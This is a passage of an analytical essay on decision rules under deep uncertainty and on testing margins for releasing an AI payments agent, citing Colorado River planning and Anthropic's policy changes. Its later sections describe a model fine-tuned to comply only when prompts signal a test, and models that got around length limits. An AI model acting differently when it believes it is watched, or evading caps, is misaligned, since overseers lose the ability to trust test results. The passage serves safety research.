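*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) lists the axioms in an updated form. Maximin and minimax regret share most of them. For example, both rules rank an option above any other that is worse in every state, and describing a state in more detail without changing its payoffs doesn't affect either rule's ranking.

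Removing an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others, but not how maximin ranks them. If a regulator bans full release, the best payoff at the expected pressure falls from 10 to 6. The largest regret of withholding then falls from 10 to 6, while that of restricted release stays at 8. The developer would now withhold the agent instead of choosing restricted release. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses such reversals to identify ambiguity in people's choices. For a safety decision they are a practical weakness, because someone who wants a release approved could add a tempting but reckless option to the list. An evaluator who uses minimax regret should therefore fix the options in advance.

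Maximin has the opposite problem, because a loss that the decision can't affect can change which option ranks first. Suppose doubled pressure would also lower the developer's payoff by 20 through its other products, whatever it decides about this agent. The regrets stay the same, because every option loses the same amount in that state. But the lowest payoffs become −100 for full release, −15 for restricted release and −20 for withholding, so under maximin the developer would now release the restricted agent instead of withholding it.

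Puppe and Schlag also show that the axioms single out maximin only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in a bad state is lower than every payoff in the good ones, Milnor's axioms also permit ignoring the bad state. The release table nearly fits this case, since its last column shares only the value 0 with the other two. A developer who ignored that column would choose restricted release for its guaranteed payoff of 5. When one state is far worse than the rest, the axioms therefore support worst-case reasoning less than they seem to.

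In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that ranks each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. In the release table, the developer withholds if the weight on the best payoff is below 57%, chooses full release if it is above 96%, and chooses restricted release in between. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that a rule meeting four plausible conditions can depend only on the best and worst payoffs. The middle payoff of restricted release could then fall from 5 to −7 without affecting the choice. The four conditions become contradictory if we add the mild requirement that an option should rank higher when it is better in one state and no worse in the others, so better mathematics can't settle the disagreement over which rule to use.

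### Planning with many simulated futures

Three states are very few for a product that many offices will use. Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and colleagues developed for long-term policy, uses computers to examine thousands of futures instead. According to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, its purpose is to improve decisions, not predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

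1. Decision makers and analysts set out the goals, the possible plans and the uncertainties.
2. Analysts simulate each plan in many plausible futures and store the results.
3. They search the results for conditions under which a plan fails.
4. Decision makers compare the trade-offs, or return to the first step with a revised plan.

The revised plan is often adaptive, starting with modest commitments and changing over time. A signpost is a quantity that people monitor, and a trigger is the value at which they act. The developer might begin with restricted release and monitor how often an approver is away for more than two days. If this happened in more than 5% of requests, the developer would tell the agent to hold those payments.

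A recent application is on the Colorado River, where the operating rules for two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how the US agency that runs the dams analysed possible replacements. The agency combined 400 sequences of future river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to make 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060. It then simulated every plan in every future and ranked the plans by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month.

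An algorithm then searched 15 statistics of river flow, such as the average flow during the driest ten years, for the one that best separated success from failure. One plan, called Supply Driven, would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. During the worst ten-year drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, it averaged 11.8 million. Planners could see that a similar drought would probably make the plan fail, without having to agree on how likely such a drought was.

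The analysis didn't settle which plan to adopt. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation's summary of its January draft, compared five alternatives but named no preferred one because the states, tribes and other parties hadn't reached a consensus. It warned that even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. The July version, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), refers to a preferred alternative, under which the agency may eventually develop guidelines.

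### What an AI version would need

An AI developer can run the real agent in 1,200 simulated offices, an advantage over a river manager, who cannot run the real river 1,200 times. Because the agent acts partly at random, each office would need repeated runs. With 30 runs per office, the developer would have 36,000 results to check, and the agent might still recognise the simulation.

The search for failure conditions also depends on what the developer records. River planners had flow statistics for every future. The developer could record the deadline, the amount at stake and the approver's absence, and the search might show that the agent fails when the approver is away for three days and the supplier threatens to end the contract. But if the supplier's legalistic writing style caused the failures and nobody recorded it, the failures would seem random.

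A developer also needs to choose the goal carefully. If the goal is only to earn a positive payoff, full and restricted release both succeed in two of the three states in the release table, although full release loses 100 in the third and restricted release loses only 8. The developer could add a second goal, such as never losing more than 10, which restricted release meets in every state.

For signposts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers based on observable indicators. For example, forecasters would revise slower forecasts once AI systems automate more than half of AI research. Triggers for the office agent would have to work much faster than those for a reservoir, which falls over months. The agent can make an unapproved payment within seconds of the first warning sign, and its copies may do the same elsewhere. The developer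 should therefore monitor conditions that precede a failure, such as an absent approver, rather than wait for failures.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version for governments. For each of four kinds of AI threat, they planned scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They rated how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario and compared several decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. When the rankings match, a government can act before it agrees on a rule. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and relied on its own judgement instead of simulations. The pilot therefore mainly shows that the procedure is workable.

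### Who draws the set

These methods all depend on someone's choice of states, probabilities or futures. For the river, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) makes that choice unusually easy to inspect. The agency took 200 flow sequences from three existing collections, then used an algorithm to pick 200 more that differed as much as possible from those already chosen and from each other. Before picking the last 150, it removed 996 of 5,600 candidates because it considered their very high flows dubious.

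Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some outsiders criticized the flow estimates for not allowing for future scarcity caused by climate change. Adding more dry futures would lower the share of futures in which most plans keep the reservoirs high enough, and might change how the plans rank. The failure condition of 11.9 million acre-feet depends less on the mix of futures, so it is more useful to people who disagree about the future.

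AI developers have an interest in choosing a narrow set of probabilities. A developer who caps the probability of untested pressure at 5% can release the restricted agent, while a regulator who sets the cap at 40% would withhold it. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) shows how to combine several experts' sets by taking weighted averages. Suppose one expert caps the probability at 2% and another at 50%. With equal weights, the combined cap is 26%, and the developer releases the restricted agent. If the pessimist's weight could be as high as 80%, the cap rises to about 40%, and the developer withholds it. The formula makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

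A state that nobody has listed is harder to handle. In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) expands an ambiguity set by a radius in case the statistical model is wrong. The radius is measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference distribution, so no finite radius can add such an event. Other distances can, but only if the event is already in the table with a payoff.

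The last column of the release table is meant to cover pressures that are not listed. It requires a limit on the harm but no description of the pressure. The −8 for restricted release is credible only if the payment software enforces the limits whatever the agent does. If the loss could exceed 10, minimax regret would favour withholding. With a 5% cap on the probability, maxmin expected utility would still favour restricted release for losses up to 95. A hard limit on damage therefore protects against unlisted pressures better than a longer list would.

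Making the list longer is still worthwhile, for example through the scenario writing that Carpenter and colleagues propose. But a list can name the right kind of risk and still miss the important detail. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't account for the symptomless transmission that defined COVID-19.

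### Whether the rules are too cautious

Critics of worst-case rules usually object that they sacrifice large benefits to avoid unlikely harms. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative and describes minimax regret as an alternative. Kuhn and colleagues say that researchers developed distributionally robust optimisation because of similar concerns about robust optimisation, which considers the worst value in a set without using probabilities.

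These replies work for the release table. The developer withholds under maximin but releases the restricted agent under minimax regret, or with a 5% cap. But minimax regret isn't always the bolder rule, as the ban on full release showed. With an ambiguity set, how cautious the rule is depends on the cap or the radius. A developer who keeps shrinking the radius until the answer is "release" is making the decision through the choice of radius, where it is harder to see. Choosing the radius before calculating the payoffs would guard against this.

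Kuhn and colleagues also cite evidence that ambiguity aversion is widespread, including in financial markets and among rhesus macaques choosing between uncertain amounts of juice. This helps explain why people find robust decision rules appealing, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to follow them. A better defence is that Wald recommended the worst-case approach only where a prior distribution doesn't exist or is unknown. A developer with good records of ordinary payment disputes could use expected payoffs for those disputes and worst-case payoffs for untested kinds of pressure.

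Maximin doesn't always favour inaction either. The release table gives withholding a payoff of 0 in every state, which assumes that nothing can go wrong without the agent. But customers might keep using an older tool that would lose them 10 under the same untested pressure. If the developer counted that loss, the worst payoff of withholding would be −10, and maximin would favour restricted release. The developer would then need to know how the older tool behaves under that pressure.

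## Precautionary reasoning about margins

In the release table, the best decision depended on payoffs and probability limits that the developer had to invent. Precautionary reasoning needs fewer numbers. People using it start with how bad a possible harm would be and consider what they should do about it before they have proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the appeal of this reasoning to cases such as asbestos. People dismissed warnings about lung disease because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

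### Three principles with one name

The term "precautionary principle" refers to at least three different ideas. The mildest is that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. By the same reasoning, the office agent's developer couldn't refuse to add a second-signature check just because nobody had proved that the agent would make unapproved payments.

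In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in the United States and agreed that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics often misread this as a demand for absolute proof of safety, when the proponent only has to meet some agreed standard. The rule also gives companies a reason to test their products, whereas a company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has a reason not to look for problems.

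The most demanding approach is to choose options that avoid catastrophe. One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a stricter rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed limit. No finite number of tests can show that a probability is zero, so Peterson's rule would bar an AI agent from any job where it could conceivably cause a catastrophe, however large its safety margin.

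### Gardiner's conditions and a powerful AI system

Maximin is implausible as a general rule, because it ignores even very large gains. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only when four conditions hold, drawing on the work of John Rawls:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or what people know about them is extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
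3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. The premium is small, a house fire could be ruinous, and few homeowners know the probability of one.

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model that might help a small group make a biological weapon. The condition about probabilities largely holds, because there are no failure statistics for such attacks and tests can't establish very small probabilities. Whether the condition about realism holds depends on the evidence. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, which makes this threat more credible than a scenario whose mechanism nobody can describe.

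Gardiner's condition about unacceptable outcomes is only partly met. A man-made pandemic would clearly be unacceptable, but the option that maximin selects must also guarantee an acceptable outcome. A company that withholds its model can't guarantee that if a competitor releases an equally capable one. A government that could bind every developer would come much closer. Whether the condition is met for a given model may therefore depend on whether a company or a government makes the decision.

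People will disagree most about the gains. A powerful model might speed up medical research, which patients waiting for a treatment would not consider a minor benefit. Aldred, who has developed this condition further, interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. People who hold this view about pandemics will consider the condition met, but others will want to know probabilities that nobody has.

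A precaution that preserves more of the benefits will often give a weaker guarantee against catastrophe. If the company releases the model with filters that block questions about weapons, it gives up much less than it would by withholding the model, so the condition about gains is easier to meet. But filters can fail, so they don't guarantee that the company avoids the catastrophe.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions describe easy cases. Many decision rules favor a cheap measure that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so such a case doesn't show which rule to follow when the measure is expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that a handful of practices in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak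 to strong.

Philosophers also disagree about which choice is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson, who co-wrote the paper defending safety factors as a complement to probabilities, gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
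|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people would do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer to base precaution on minimax regret, under which people should treat the lake, because the largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for doing nothing.

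### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel wants a principle that also works in hard cases, and starts from the Rio idea. Steel calls this idea a meta-principle because it restricts which decision rules can be used but doesn't select a policy. For example, it can't determine whether the limit for arsenic in drinking water should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion, but it excludes any rule that prevents a regulator from acting until the science is certain.

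To apply the precautionary principle, people specify a harm, how much evidence of it they require, and the precaution they will take in response. The precaution must be proportional to the threat, which Steel takes to require consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

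Suppose the office agent's developer wants to avoid any loss that would bankrupt a customer, and starts with the rule "avoid anything that might cause such a loss". The agent might cause one, but so might the older tool that customers would use instead. The rule fails the consistency requirement because it forbids both releasing the agent and withholding it.

The developer could instead require evidence from tests or past incidents. Tests have shown that the agent makes unapproved payments at pressure 10, while nothing suggests that payment software requiring a second signature bankrupts anyone. The developer can then consistently recommend the software. Withholding the agent might also be consistent, but it costs more, so the software is the more efficient precaution.

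### Whether precaution forbids every option

The consistency requirement is meant to answer an objection by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because inaction, strict regulation and every step in between create risks of their own. Releasing an AI model, for example, might help an attacker, delaying it might deprive patients of a treatment, and restricting it might drive users to a less careful company.

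Sunstein suggests that the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For instance, people pay more attention to the risks of air travel than to those of heat waves because plane crashes come to mind more easily. But Sunstein grants that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can be worthwhile, much like buying insurance.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the harms from acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel thinks this reply needs more work. One common remedy is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, but a precaution's side effects can meet that minimum too. Another is to consider only the danger the precaution targets, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, but Steel finds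 no justification for ignoring antibiotic resistance. The consistency requirement instead holds side effects to the same standard as the original threat.

For AI, the strength of Sunstein's objection depends on the precaution. The objection is weak against delaying a release for a month to install filters, since the delay adds hardly any catastrophic risk. If one company pauses indefinitely while others continue, the objection is fairly strong, because less careful developers may take the lead, which might itself end in catastrophe. A rule against every plausible catastrophe would then forbid both the pause and the release.

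Sunstein also considers the mild Rio version trivial because everyone already accepts that action doesn't require absolute proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is doubtful, since in many historical cases people cited missing proof to argue against regulation.

### Separating threats from mere possibilities

If precaution applies only to plausible threats, people need a way to recognise them. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2004) examines arguments of the form "this could lead to disaster, so we shouldn't do it", which are common in debates about nanotechnology. Such an argument can be sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and wants to pull the trigger for fun, "it might be loaded" is a good reason to stop, even if nobody has reason to think it is. But people can make similar arguments against almost any action,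 because it might set off a chain of events that ends in war.

Hansson proposes two tests, which *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) calls symmetry tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents a war.
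- **Alternative causes.** Is the harm just as plausible without the action? Nanotechnology might widen inequality, but so might any other useful technology.

If the answer to either question is yes, the original argument loses its force. This holds even when people can't tell which possibility is more plausible, so the tests don't require probabilities.

Some odd phrase might one day make the office agent empty a firm's account, but a human clerk might also do something inexplicable, so this risk alone is no reason to prefer the clerk. A fraudster, however, might find one message that works on every copy of the agent. Clerks at a thousand different firms don't share a weakness in this way, so this second risk passes the test of alternative causes and justifies a precaution, such as a limit on total payments per day.

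The tests can also dismiss too much. With a new technology, two possibilities may seem equally plausible only because nobody has studied either, so a vague hope could cancel out a real danger. Betz describes such arguments as weak and preliminary, since more elaborate reasoning will replace them. Hansson also lists features that make a possibility more serious, including novelty and a lack of limits in space and time. An AI agent with thousands of copies is new and can spread quickly, so developers should be slow to dismiss a specific threat from it.

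### Why precaution doesn't give a number

Precaution can help settle which errors are worse. A developer can reject a safe agent, which is a false alarm, or accept an unsafe one, which is a miss. Researchers usually guard more against false alarms, because a false finding can mislead later work. Many defenders of precaution would have regulators tolerate more false alarms, because missing a danger may cause a disaster.

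For the office agent, suppose that a false alarm costs $10,000 in delayed sales and a miss costs $990,000. To minimise the expected cost, the firm should accept the agent only if the probability that it is unsafe is below:

10,000 / (10,000 + 990,000) = 1%

The firm must therefore be 99% confident that the agent is safe. The required safety factor depends on how large the errors in the estimates of pressure and onset level tend to be. Suppose these errors combine into a single lognormal multiple that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The table shows the required factor for two sizes of typical error, defined as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

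| Required confidence | Typical error of 1.35 times | Typical error of 3.6 times |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 99% | 2 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 2.5 | 52 |

A more cautious firm will choose a lower row, but being cautious doesn't help it choose a column. Two firms that both insist on 99% confidence could end up with factors of 2 and 20. Under deep uncertainty, a firm doesn't know the size of the typical error or whether the distribution has this shape.

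Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't supply the missing information. If testing to a factor of 2 costs $20,000 and testing to a factor of 20 costs $2 million, efficiency favours the cheaper test only if it meets the safety target, and the firm doesn't know whether it does. The economist Alan Randall's general form of the principle has the same gap. It calls for a remedy more potent than R if the evidence for a threat is stronger than E and the threat is more serious than T, but somebody still has to choose all three values.

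Some philosophers treat the toxicologists' factor of 100 as a precautionary default, an assumption that regulators use until they have better information. AI developers could adopt a similar default. Precaution would justify setting a fairly large default and replacing it when evidence arrives, but the number would still come from convention or judgement.

How much a safety margin should shrink as evidence arrives depends on the reason for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from a greater concern for bad outcomes, which can remain even when people know the probabilities. It argues that this concern is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, a firm with excellent failure statistics might still want a larger margin than a calculation of expected costs would give.

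Recital (g) in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which invokes the precautionary principle, also doesn't specify how far beyond the expected pressure a company should test. It applies the principle to identifying risks, where companies should take account of current trends in adoption and research. This may lengthen the list of threats.

### Acting without proof in May 2025

Anthropic applied precautionary reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under its policy at the time, this was enough to justify the safeguards, even though the company hadn't established that the model had this ability.

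The safeguards included classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic says it could implement them on its own and at reasonable cost. In Steel's terms this was an easy case for consistency, because nobody had a strong reason to think the classifiers themselves might lead to a catastrophe. The company could also act without knowing how far the model was from the threshold, because it only had to decide who bore the burden of proof and whether a false alarm would be worse than a miss.

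### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 the uncertainty had become a lasting problem. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models did too well on quick biological tests for the company to argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

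Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty did little to persuade outsiders. An ambiguous result was enough reason to act for a company that had promised to show that its models were safe, but not for people who wanted evidence of danger first. This also counts against Sunstein's view that everyone already follows the Rio principle.

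Version 3.0 of the company's policy, published that month, kept the ASL-3 safeguards but changed the rules for higher capability levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had previously started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The company also dropped its commitment to pause when it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and promised instead to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk.

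Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world might become less safe. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to take very expensive measures or even pause.

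The argument that a pause might hand the lead to less careful companies is an example of Sunstein's objection, and Hansson's test of alternative effects applies to it. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act together. The competition is real, so losing the lead to less careful companies is more than a mere possibility. But it is much less clear whether that harm would outweigh the benefits of the signal and any joint action, so the argument doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

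Critics object most to Anthropic itself judging the "strong argument" for safety that its new policy relies on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes, "They decide what is a good argument", and thinks the company could always convince itself if a release mattered enough. On this view, the older safety levels were valuable because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its commitments. Mowshowitz also notes that if Anthropic does less than it says the whole industry must do, its measures are insufficient by its own standard.

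Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They share the concern that the company largely evaluates its own work, because independent review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

This criticism is persuasive about the burden of proof. If a developer both makes the argument for safety and decides whether it is good enough, the burden can become very light. Commercial pressure is most likely to affect that decision when the evidence is ambiguous. An outside judge would help, but Mowshowitz acknowledges that a government with a veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. The problem is smaller for the office agent, because the customer's auditor could set the standard before testing begins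 and read the logs afterwards.

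## Whether any finite testing margin can be defended

Suppose the customer's auditor requires the office agent to pass every test up to pressure level 8, twice the expected level. The agent passes because it follows its rules up to level 9. A sceptic could still object that the auditor had no good reason to stop at 8, and would have had none for stopping at 80 or 800.

### The sceptical argument

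1. Nobody knows an upper limit on the pressure an AI system will meet in use.
2. Onset levels vary by an unknown amount between situations, runs and model versions.
3. Passing at the tested levels is evidence about untested situations only if some assumption links the two.
4. No such linking assumption is justified.
5. A testing margin is defensible only if somebody has shown that it covers everything the system will meet.

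Therefore, no finite testing margin is defensible.

Testers always leave some situations untried, and their results carry no information about those situations without an assumption linking them to the tested ones. The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts much of this reasoning. The possible inputs and outputs of a capable AI system are effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance. But the paper compares safety testing to clinical trials, which make claims about treatments more reliable even though they can't cover every patient. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a margin has to provide comprehensive assurance or only make safety claims more reliable.

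### Two agents that pass the same tests

A simple example supports the premise about linking assumptions. Agent A never pays without approval. Agent B behaves exactly like A, except that it pays at once if a supplier mentions a ferry strike. However many tests there are, the two agents produce the same results if none of the tests mentions a ferry strike. An auditor who thought A was nine times as likely as B before the tests should therefore still think so after a million of them. Adding a ferry strike to the tests would expose B, but another agent could fail on some other untested topic.

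Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two agents respond identically throughout the tests, no rule based on the test records can distinguish them better than chance. The probability of a record depends on what the tester does and how the agent responds, so each possible record has the same probability for both agents.

Tests can miss unsafe behavior even when the agent isn't deceptive. In one of Santos-Grueiro's illustrations, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that steers by the guardrails looks just like one that avoids lava until the guardrails are missing.

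Santos-Grueiro also built a real example by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled a test, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. This shows that developers can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training methods, but not how often one arises by accident. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional because it assumes that a pair like A and B exists.

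The construction applies equally to bridges. No finite number of crossings can rule out a bridge that collapses only under blue lorries. Engineers ignore it because, according to mechanics, a lorry's colour has no effect on how steel fails. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request are irrelevant to a language model. In PropensityBench, harmless-sounding tool names nearly quadrupled one model's failures. The sceptic's case is therefore much stronger for AI agents than for bridges, but only because the available linking assumptions are weaker.

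### Capping the pressure

Even if pressure has no known limit, a developer can impose one. For example, a boiler's designer doesn't need to know how hot the fire could get, because a relief valve opens before the steam reaches a dangerous pressure.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach for AI. They use the term "viability domain" for a region of operation in which a system stays safe. Operators can monitor a reactor core through a few measurements, such as temperature and flow, without modelling it in detail, and a simple guard can keep the core inside its viability domain. A guard for the office agent could check the deadline, the amount and the number of steps taken, and pass the request to a person if any of them left the tested range.

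| Kind of pressure | Possible cap | What escapes the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A person handles anything due within two hours | A supplier's story that disaster is an hour away |
| Stakes | No payment above $500 | A claim that a small payment will save a large contract |
| Long tasks | The agent stops after 20 steps | A dispute that resumes the next day |
| Threats | A filter removes threatening messages | A veiled threat that the filter misses |
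| Blocked tasks | The agent can hand over any request without penalty | An agent that keeps trying anyway |

Persuasion in free text is the hardest kind of pressure to cap. Software can enforce limits on things it can count, such as dollars, hours and steps, but it can't reliably measure how strongly a supplier's wording pushes the agent, and a fraudster can keep changing the wording.

A cap can also pressure an agent to get around it, since an agent that reaches its spending limit, for example, can't continue its task. In the website incidents of October 2026, several models got around a length limit. The developer should therefore enforce caps outside the agent.

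Caps also depend on how each customer sets up the agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's tools, sessions and permissions take practical effect at deployment, so the agent may gain excessive authority only at release. If a customer raises the spending limit to $50,000, the developer's tests at $500 no longer cover the amount at risk.

Where a cap is impossible, engineers of critical systems sometimes agree on a worst event that the design must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby note that listing enough such events for AI may be difficult. Even experienced engineers can misjudge them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

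A developer can go further by removing free text altogether. Suppose the agent sees only one of 50 supplier numbers, 20 ranges of amounts, 10 ranges of deadlines and 3 approval states. That makes 30,000 possible requests, and the developer can test each of them many times. The developer then needs almost no linking assumption. But a firm whose requests are this simple could probably use ordinary payment software instead of an AI agent.

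### Evidence that could link tests to use

Onset levels vary by an unknown amount, but a developer can remove some of the variation by freezing the model version, its instructions and its tools. Repeated tests can measure some of the rest. Variation across untested situations remains, so the developer still needs an assumption linking test results to those situations.

One candidate is that the tests look almost exactly like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can then differ between the two:

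difference ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations give about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and real requests are equally common, and the agent's only clue identifies each correctly 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the failure rates in tests and in use can differ by at most 10 percentage points. To reduce this to 0.1 points, the clue could be right no more than about 50.05% of the time. Replayed disputes might come fairly close, but high-pressure tests are easier to recognise, so the link between failure rates in tests and in use is weakest under high pressure, where the margin most depends on it.

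Knowing how the agent works internally would provide a better link. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI assurance lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". For the office agent, such a theory would lead from its refusals in 3,000 tests to the claim that it will refuse in offices. If researchers could show that the agent always checks the approval record and that a supplier's wording can't influence this check, they would have something like the engineer's reason for ignoring the colour of lorries.

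Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, can't yet provide this. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour and not a superficial habit. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find unusual mechanisms by comparing a model with a panel of reference models. Its controlled tests involved only three hidden objectives, which the researchers had implanted in two model families. The method also treats a weakness as normal if every model in the panel shares it, which is a serious gap for a developer whose models all give way to the same kind of pressure.

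Researchers' explanations of internal features are also uncertain. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses language models to judge its automated descriptions, and warns that treating the descriptions as established explanations could lead to misplaced confidence. Asking a model about its own motives cannot replace that evidence, because its answers can be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B made false confessions on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviour, including that it had a hidden objective. For now, evidence from inside a model is more useful for finding reasons to distrust it than for showing that there are none.

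The training process is another source of evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. For the office agent, a developer could show that training never rewarded an unapproved payment. That would make an agent like B less likely but can't rule one out, since a model may learn an unintended rule that still fits its training examples. In experiments, small amounts of conflicting data late in training have also overridden what a model learned earlier.

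Experience with earlier models can help if the new one is probably no worse. In the vehicle example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 500 clean scenarios in the old setting raise confidence above its starting value of 80% before the vehicle completes any in the new setting. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of it, compared with 14% of the old one. AI developers rarely have such a reason to believe that retraining made a model no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes similar methods for upgraded vehicles, and these methods also depend on assumptions about improvement or on prior confidence.

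The premise that no linking assumption is justified is therefore too strong. If an agent's job is narrow, its version is frozen and its tests are realistic, it is reasonable to expect it to behave under ordinary pressure much as it did in the tests. The sceptic is largely right that no such assumption is justified for much higher pressure, unlisted kinds of pressure or new model versions.

### Five meanings of "defensible"

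The sceptic's last premise treats a margin as defensible only if it covers everything the system will meet. The office agent's factor of 2.5 shows that "defensible" can be understood in other ways.

| Meaning | What the firm would say | Can the firm defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The agent will never pay without approval | No |
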